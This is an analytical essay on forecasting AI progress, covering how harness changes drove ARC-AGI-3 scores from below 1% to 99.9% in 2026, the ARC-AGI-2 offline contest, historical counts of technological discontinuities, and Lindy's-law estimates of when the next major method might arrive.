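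The time-horizon forecast looked too cautious early in the year. It expected growth from just under five hours to 24, or about 2.3 doublings. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so more than half of those doublings had already happened. Cotra warned that METR, which measures time horizons, would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, so some of any later rise could come from the change in tasks.

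AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran their survey again for 2026, with a deadline of 25 January. The year's most dramatic jump came on a benchmark released two months after the deadline.

### Games without instructions

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a collection of original turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. An agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to work out what these actions do and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned on harder levels.

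The games come in three sets of differing difficulty. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses another 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, and the last 55 are fully private and reserved for a contest. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, explains that the public games are easier and that the private ones use mostly different mechanics. Scores on the public and semi-private sets are therefore not comparable.

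The score measures how quickly an agent learns each level:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by a better-than-average player among those who finished the level. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as that player scores 1%, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that matches the player scores 100%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels have more weight.

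This rule can turn a moderate improvement into a large jump, because halving the number of actions quadruples the score. ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the median person, so an agent that needs six times as many gets nothing for the level, while one that needs just under five times as many gets about 4%.

Every leading model scored below 1% at release. The launch announcement gave 0.26% for frontier AI, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, and the current version of the paper lists 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People can solve every game, and the announcement puts the human score at 100%. But OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

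### From below 1% to 99.9%

The verified scores barely moved for three months. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best verified score on 30 June was 1.5%, from Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and OpenAI investigated why a model that could solve open problems in mathematics still scored so low.

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had already looked for the causes of earlier failures. The foundation wrote out a strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare that strategy with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. OpenAI did a similar analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the harness caused much of the problem.

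OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost what it had seen early in the game.

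OpenAI turned on two settings already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarized the history when it grew too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Because the score is squared, using 41% fewer actions on the same levels could have produced that gain alone, but the model also finished more levels. In one game it solved all six, where no leading model had got past the first with the official harness.

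Independent developers had scored much higher by then. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores on the public games, lists scores of 99.0% on 15 July, 99.9% on 19 July and 100% on 29 July. A coding agent called baseline1, which cost $400 to run, achieved the 99.0% score.

Baseline1 writes a Python program that imitates the game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. This suits the scoring rule, because only moves in the real game count as actions. An agent can try thousands of moves in its own simulation without adding to its action count, and it can take a long time to do so. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), baseline1's median playthrough took almost four and a half hours, and the longest took 53 hours.

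Better harnesses explain most of these gains. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that its harness scored 85.1% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test. The two runs had different budgets, so the comparison is approximate.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% on the same games with a "Provider Adapter" that preserves its reasoning and compacts long histories, as OpenAI had recommended. The table lists the two sets of games separately.

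| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Semi-private games | Public games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | – | 38.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | NVIDIA's | – | 85.1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | – |

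The rise from 7.8% to 99.9% on the semi-private games came from both a new model and a new harness, the adapter. Changing the model while keeping the standard harness added about 55 points, and switching to the adapter then added 37. The split might differ if the harness were changed first, but nobody has published a semi-private score for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the adapter.

The adapter mattered more when the model did less thinking per turn. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter. The standard run also cost more ($48,090 against $19,285), because the model needed more turns to play the games.

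### Should a better harness count as progress?

ARC Prize had good reason to use a plain harness. An engineer who knows the games can build strategies into the software, and the score then reflects the engineer's intelligence as well as the model's. In an example from the foundation's launch paper, researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. According to ARC Prize, a team that won a mid-contest prize for ARC-AGI-3 also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict its score on the hidden ones.

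That objection applies strongly to a harness with game-specific strategies but only weakly to OpenAI's two settings. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning gives it no information about how any game works. GPT-6 Astra's result on the semi-private games also shows that the benefit extends beyond the public set.

A standard harness is still useful because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. The choice of harness also affects which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

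### What a forecaster could have seen

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in one run and 38.3% in another, with the same training compute, release date and capability index. Any forecast based only on those inputs would have been the same for both runs.

Scores on other tests suggested that the models had unused ability. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles, and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten Pokémon FireRed and completed a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The model played that game in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which uses both of the settings that the official harness lacked.

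These hints would not have produced a reliable number. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and, with an adapter, 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences among top ARC-AGI-2 scores therefore do very little to help predict ARC-AGI-3 scores.

ARC Prize argued that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject, and that people can reason in unfamiliar settings where models can't. If so, a model could do very well on familiar kinds of problem and still fail at new games. That would explain high scores elsewhere and near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 just as well as a faulty harness would.

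Running the same model with a different harness could distinguish between the two explanations, and outsiders did this early. The community leaderboard lists an agent by Alexis Fox and colleagues at 50.2% on the public games, dated 13 March, before the benchmark's official release. The agent used models available at the time to search and analyze the game logs with code. Another agent reached 63.1% in May, and a third reached 78.4% on 1 July, when the best verified score on the semi-private games was still about 1.5%.

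Forecasters who followed these results would have had months of warning that a large jump was possible. They would have needed to discount the scores, since developers reported their own results on easier games and could tailor their software to those games. But easier games don't obviously explain a gap as large as the one between 50% and 1.5%, and checking whether they did would have cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars.

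In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) verified a harness from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at almost 40 times the cost per task. ARC Prize predicted then that general improvements of this kind would move into commercial systems. The ARC-AGI-3 paper repeated the prediction and forecast significant progress on harnesses in 2026. That forecast was right, although it didn't specify a score or date.

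The date the jump appeared on the official leaderboard also depended on a decision by ARC Prize. The launch paper ruled out special harnesses for official scores, but by September ARC Prize was also publishing results with the Provider Adapter. Technical trends might have shown that models could do much better with memory, but not when ARC Prize would start counting such results.

### A contest with fixed hardware

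ARC Prize also ran a contest in 2026 on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow a hidden rule, and a program must apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% on the private puzzles, allows two guesses per grid, bans internet access and requires winners to publish their code.

The foundation announced the results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to Faisal, and four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the score comes from the hidden part of the test. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

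Contestants had little computing power. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the limit as four Nvidia L4 chips with 24 gigabytes of memory each, for 12 hours. One run covers 240 hidden puzzles, which leaves 12 chip-minutes per puzzle. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, that is enough for about 62,000 tokens per test grid. In 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on a single ARC puzzle.

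The computing budget seems to have been about the same in 2025 as in 2026. ARC Prize put the cost of the 2025 winning entry at $0.20 per puzzle, or $48 for 240 puzzles. A full run under the 2026 limits takes 48 chip-hours, which would also cost $48 at a plausible price of $1 per chip-hour. The rise from 24% to 91% is therefore hard to explain by more computing power at test time.

Better open models and better engineering are more likely explanations. The 2025 winner used a model with 4 billion parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's running leaderboard using an open model with 176 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that model would need 352 gigabytes, far more than the 96 gigabytes available. The entry removed some of the model's sub-networks and stored most of the rest at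 about three bits per parameter. It also used several agents that wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another that revised their answers.

Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. That makes a viability threshold harder for forecasters to use, because no one technique determined when the score would rise. Methods also improved at small scale. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the running leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score.

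Some of the gain may come from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that ARC puzzles are well represented in the training of leading models, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly named the colors that ARC uses for each number, though the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Developers can also generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. That would improve a model's performance on ARC-AGI-2 more than on unfamiliar problems.

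The scores of large commercial models predicted the contest result better than hardware did. In December 2025, the best verified commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% in June 2026, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July, five months before the contest results. A forecaster who expected small open systems to match the commercial models by the end of the year would have come very close to the winning score.

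The same rule would have been too optimistic for the ARC-AGI-3 contest, which allowed one chip for nine hours with no network access, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on the semi-private games in September, but Tufa Labs won the contest in December with 72.56%. That is still a high score for such a small system. In ARC Prize's results, V4.1 Flash, one of DeepSeek's open models, scored 5.8% in October, though on different games and without the contestants' months of specialized engineering.

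## Unknown methods and too few past cases

Forecasters can estimate dates only for the techniques they have listed. Someone who lists ten techniques, finds the right threshold for each and projects compute perfectly still has no estimate for an eleventh. A technique can be missing from the list because nobody has invented it, a company is keeping it secret, or it is public but few people think it matters.

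Nobody in 2016 could have listed the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. At best, a forecaster could have estimated how often equally important methods appear.

When a method is secret, only a few people know what is coming. Outsiders, for example, had no detailed recipe for a model like o1 until four months after its release, when DeepSeek published one. A company's silence is also hard to interpret. As of March 2025, Anthropic had not released Claude 3.5 Opus, though it had said it would probably do so in late 2024. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) could only guess that the model wasn't very impressive.

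A capability index can detect the effect of a secret method once the method starts to raise public scores, but detection takes longer if few developers have it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found in simulations that detection was 27% faster when an acceleration affected every model than when it affected a quarter of them.

Carlini is also an example of an expert who underrated a published method. From about 2018 to 2021, he studied language models but considered them fun toys with no practical use. He expected that training a model to predict the next word would never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs, and he kept this view even after GPT-3. Forecasters can do more about this gap than about the other two, because anyone can try a published technique on a newer model.

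### What four jumps can show

A forecaster can allow for unlisted methods by counting past jumps. Suppose they count four since the end of 2014: the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, reasoning models in 2024, and better harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. That is an average of one every three years.

If jumps arrive independently and at a constant rate, the forecaster can calculate an exact 95% interval for that rate from the four jumps in 12 years. At the lower limit, the expected number of jumps in 12 years is 1.09, and the chance of four or more is 2.5%. At the upper limit, the expected number is 10.24, and the chance of four or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing by 12 gives 0.09 to 0.85 jumps a year, or one every 1.2 to 11 years. The chance of at least one jump in the next year is 1 − exp(−rate), so it could be from 9% to 57%.

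Waiting for more data would take too long. At one jump every three years, observing about 35 jumps would take a century, and the upper limit on the estimated rate would still be twice the lower one. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, since three of the four jumps came in the last five years.

The count depends on the definition as well. The table shows how the interval changes when the forecaster is stricter or more generous.

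| What counts as a jump | Number in 12 years | 95% interval for the average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only sharp leaps on a benchmark within about two months (reasoning models and ARC-AGI-3) | 2 | 1.7 to 50 years |
| All four except the harnesses | 3 | 1.4 to 19 years |
| All four | 4 | 1.2 to 11 years |
| All four and four smaller ones | 8 | 0.8 to 3.5 years |

Whether a forecaster counts a past jump can depend on the measure, even when the models and the statistical test are the same. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgment of AI systems with that of human experts, looked for a change of trend in two of its measures. For each possible date, it fitted one line to the models before and another to the models after, then checked how much better the two lines fitted than a single line. The most likely date was 11 December 2025 on both measures. The break was clear on one measure,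 but on the other it could easily have been chance (p = 0.12).

### Attempts at a systematic count

The research group AI Impacts has tried to count jumps across the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a technology has been gaining 2 units a year and then gains 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years.

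The group counted a jump as a discontinuity if it equaled more than 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and as a large one if it equaled more than 100. It found 88 discontinuities in 38 trends, caused by 63 events. Only ten events caused a large discontinuity that also broke clearly from a well-established trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

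Two famous advances in AI are not on the list. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that did much to popularize deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the previous two years of competition. The rating of the best chess program never jumped ten or more years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018.

Ten years of progress in a single jump is a very high bar for modern AI. The step from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 was worth about ten months of progress at the old rate on Epoch AI's capability index, but o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 was about 57 years ahead of a straight line through the previous four years of scores. Reasoning models therefore count as a substantial discontinuity on ARC-AGI-1 but not on Epoch's index.

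The number of past jumps also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. AI Impacts found 11 discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it assumed earlier progress was linear or exponential, and none when it assumed a hyperbola.

Jumps were also more common in narrow measures. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. In six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose, the average was 0.3, and none of the discontinuities was large. Six trends are weak evidence, but the pattern is consistent with the difference between ARC-AGI-1 and the capability index.

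These figures can't serve as a base rate because AI Impacts set out to find jumps. It collected around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many from questions it posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It calls its count a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends.

Starting from a list of benchmarks instead of remembered jumps avoids some of this problem. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used record scores in language and computer vision from the website Papers With Code. An algorithm sorted 1,079 score histories from 654 benchmarks by shape. Scores rose continuously in 460 histories, soon leveled off in 378, and stagnated and then rose sharply in 241, or 22%.

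That 22% doesn't measure how often new methods cause jumps either. Steady progress along an S-curve can also produce a flat start followed by a steep rise, and one new method can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks at once. Ott and colleagues noticed a slight cluster of large gains on language tasks around 2018 and 2019. They also included only histories with at least five record scores over at least a year, which leaves out benchmarks that researchers tried once and abandoned.

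A jump's size, measured as a share of the total rise so far, can shrink as new results come in. By that measure, o3's jump on FrontierMath was 100% of the total rise in December 2024 but 57% a year later.

### The techniques people forget

Histories of AI include techniques that worked once there was enough compute, but mostly leave out those that got the compute and still failed. A forecaster who studies only the remembered successes will conclude that promising ideas usually need only scale to work.

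Suppose people remember 10 techniques that started working when models grew large enough, and have forgotten another 40 that never did. The success rate then looks like 100% but is really 20%. Any date calculated from a compute threshold assumes that the technique will work at some scale. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that compute will pass the threshold by 2028, and only one such technique in five ever works, the chance of a working technique by then is 10%.

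People remember skeptics just as selectively. In *Any changes to your median timeline until AGI*, a researcher recalls telling a professor in 2014 or 2015 that deep learning looked like all the previous hype cycles in AI. The researcher thinks this was basically correct until transformers arrived. People retell stories like this because the skeptic turned out to be wrong, and they seldom tell one about someone who correctly dismissed an earlier wave.

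The best available record that includes failures comes from ordinary computer science. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) took 113 problems described as important in textbooks, such as sorting a list, and traced every improvement in the worst-case speed of the algorithms that solve them exactly. About half the problems had seen little or no improvement, while 14% had seen transformative improvement. The gains were large but rare, averaging 1.44 per problem after the first algorithm.

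Sherry and Thompson warn against generalizing from a few cases. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from faster processors in many areas. Its evidence came from one type of problem, solving systems of linear equations. Among the problems Sherry and Thompson could compare, algorithms had improved faster than hardware for only 18% with inputs of a thousand items, and for 43% with inputs of a billion.

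A similar record for AI would start with a list of techniques drawn at random from the papers of a given year, before anyone knew which would succeed. For each technique, researchers would note what its inventors thought it lacked and the largest model anyone had tried it on. They would then retest every technique on newer models every year or two and publish the failures. A technique that nobody has tried at scale would count as undecided, because counting it as a failure would bias the success rate downward. The researchers would also define a jump in advance by specifying the benchmark, the harness, the size of the rise and the time allowed. Nobody appears to have built such a dataset, and the retests would be expensive.

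### Lindy's law

Without that dataset, a forecaster can still use the time since the last comparable advance. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander applies it to AI to answer the argument that human-level AI must be far away because it needs a fundamentally new method. The transformer is nine years old, so Alexander expects a median wait of nine more years for an equally important advance, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within about five.

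Both numbers come from one formula. If the last advance was t years ago, the chance of another within the next s years is

P(arrival within s) = s / (t + s)

The formula s/(t + s) gives 50% when s = t. It gives 25% when s = t/3, which is three years for the transformer and 5.3 years for deep learning.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows where such a formula can come from. Suppose advances arrive at a constant rate k per year, but nobody knows k, and every value from 0 up to some maximum K seems equally likely. For a known k, the chance of waiting at least t years is exp(−kt). Averaging that over all the possible values of k gives

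S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1 / (Kt)

when Kt is large. The chance of waiting s more years, after t years without an advance, is S(t + s)/S(t) = t/(t + s). Subtracting this from 1 gives Alexander's formula. The expected wait grows with time because each year without an advance is evidence that the rate is low.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander offers a different intuition. Someone who walks past a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago would be very lucky to arrive less than an hour before it erupts again. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour seems quite likely.

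The physicist Carlton Caves objects to that kind of argument in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). Half of all visitors do arrive in the first half of a wait, but once visitors know how long the wait has already been, their forecast depends entirely on what they believed about such waits beforehand. The formula follows only if the probability density of a total wait T falls as 1/T². Ord's average over unknown rates also produces this density. Caves concludes that people should use the rule only when they can't identify any relevant time scale.

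To make the point, Caves in 1999 offered the rule's best-known advocate, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, $1,000 bets on six dogs over ten years old. The rule gave each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered 2:1 odds that it would not, and Gott declined. All six dogs had died by mid-2008, none having reached twice its 1999 age.

### Which advances, and which clock?

The formula gives a 2.5% chance that the next transformer-sized advance arrives within 12 weeks and a 2.5% chance that it takes more than 351 years. AI research is less predictable than a dog's lifespan, but it isn't a complete mystery, so people who know the field could probably improve on both figures.

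The larger problem is the choice of reference class. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. For an advance as important as reasoning models, the same formula gives a median wait of two years and a 25% chance within eight months. For one as important as the multi-layer perceptron, a type of neural network from 1967, the median is 59 years. The formula doesn't determine how important the next advance must be, so the forecaster has to decide.

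Recognizing a landmark method can also take years. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. If researchers published an equally important method in 2024 and nobody has noticed, the time since the last landmark should be counted from 2024. Alexander expects the next method to catch on faster because companies already have enough compute to scale it up, but they would first have to commit compute to it without knowing whether it will work.

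The formula also counts every year of research equally, although far more people work on AI now than in 2017. Owen Cotton-Barratt applies the same kind of probability distribution to the resources spent on a problem instead of the years elapsed. The median forecast is then that success will take as much more effort as people have already put in, which a growing field will supply in fewer years than have already passed. The table applies this method to the nine years since the transformer, assuming that effort has grown steadily and that each researcher-year is equally productive.

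| Yearly growth in research effort | Median wait | Wait for a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 4.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 25% | 2.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 5 months |

Growth like this breaks Lindy's law in the strict sense. Ord shows that the Lindy effect persists if the underlying rate of advances rises as a power of time, but disappears if the rate rises exponentially. If the rate grows 25% a year, the median wait for the next advance never exceeds 3.1 years, however long the field has gone without one.

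Alexander argues that new ideas usually get harder to find about as fast as a field adds researchers, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. Because AI research is growing unusually fast, he expects the next advance sooner than Lindy's law predicts and calls the law "a useful upper bound" on the wait. But this holds only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Carlini raises the possibility that reinforcement learning was a one-off trick, or that each further trick will be harder to find. Sherry and Thompson found that improvements to classic algorithms became less frequent after the 1970s, possibly because researchers had already found the easy ones.

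Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) summarizes Tom Davidson's estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, which he based on little more than the lack of success since 1956. The result depended heavily on how he measured the time since then. His central estimate was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted growth in total researcher-years, and 15% when he counted growth in the compute of the largest training run. He gave each estimate a third of the weight.

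Davidson's version also corrects a fault in the simple formula, which would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he sets the first-year chance at 1 in 300, based on other ambitious technologies. This is roughly like adding 300 years of failure to the record, and it lowers the chance of success in the 16 years after 2020 from 16/(64 + 16), or 20%, to about 16/(364 + 16), or 4%.

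Both versions assume that success is possible, but Cotton-Barratt points out that some problems turn out to have no solution. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that no further advance as important as the transformer exists should cut the three-year estimate from 25% to 20%.

### Reserving probability for unlisted methods

Forecasters can set aside some probability for methods they haven't listed, since leaving them out amounts to giving them a probability of zero. For example, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits one S-curve to the abilities of base models and another to the gains from reasoning, and projects that progress will soon level off. It acknowledges that the forecast depends on whether one expects another breakthrough as large as reasoning, but the curves have no term for one. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives an S-curve forecast from early 2026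 as its leading example of a plateau predicted too soon.

Ord's reasoning extends naturally to a record with some jumps in it. If n jumps occurred in T years, and every rate seemed equally likely at the start, then

P(at least one within s) = 1 − (T / (T + s))^(n + 1)

With n = 0, this is Alexander's formula. With four jumps in 12 years, the chance of another within a year is 33%. Only some of those jumps should count toward the reserve, because a well-informed forecaster might have listed the others. If two of the four would have been missing from a good list made a year earlier, the chance of a jump from an unlisted method within a year is 1 − (12/13)^3, or 21%. The exact interval for two events runs from 2% to 45%, so 21% is only a starting point.

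A forecast for one benchmark needs a smaller reserve, since no method helps on every benchmark. If a new method typically causes a jump on half of all benchmarks, the reserve for any one of them is about 10%. Because the trend in the capability index already reflects past inventions, the reserve should mainly widen the range of possible dates and scores, with little change to the average.

The reserve is testable only if the forecaster publishes the list of known techniques along with the forecast. The question might be whether the top score on a named benchmark, with a fixed harness, will rise by at least 20 points within eight weeks during 2027 because of a method not on the list. Someone other than the forecaster should judge the answer, and the rules should specify how to judge it if the developer never reveals its method. The rules should also define how different a method must be to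 count as new. Otherwise, the forecaster could claim afterward that a broad entry such as "better reinforcement learning" covered whatever method was used.

The Brier score, or squared error, can then compare forecasters, with lower scores being better. Someone who reserves a 20% probability for such a jump scores 0.64 in a year when one happens and 0.04 in a year when none does. Someone who reserves nothing scores 1 and 0 in the same years. If the jump happens in one year out of five, the first forecaster averages 0.16 and the second 0.20. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to something that happened.

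It would take many years to learn whether 20% was the right probability to reserve each year for a jump from an unlisted method. Even if it was, there would be a 33% chance of no such jump for five years in a row. Asking about 50 benchmarks at once would help less than it seems, because their scores tend to jump together.
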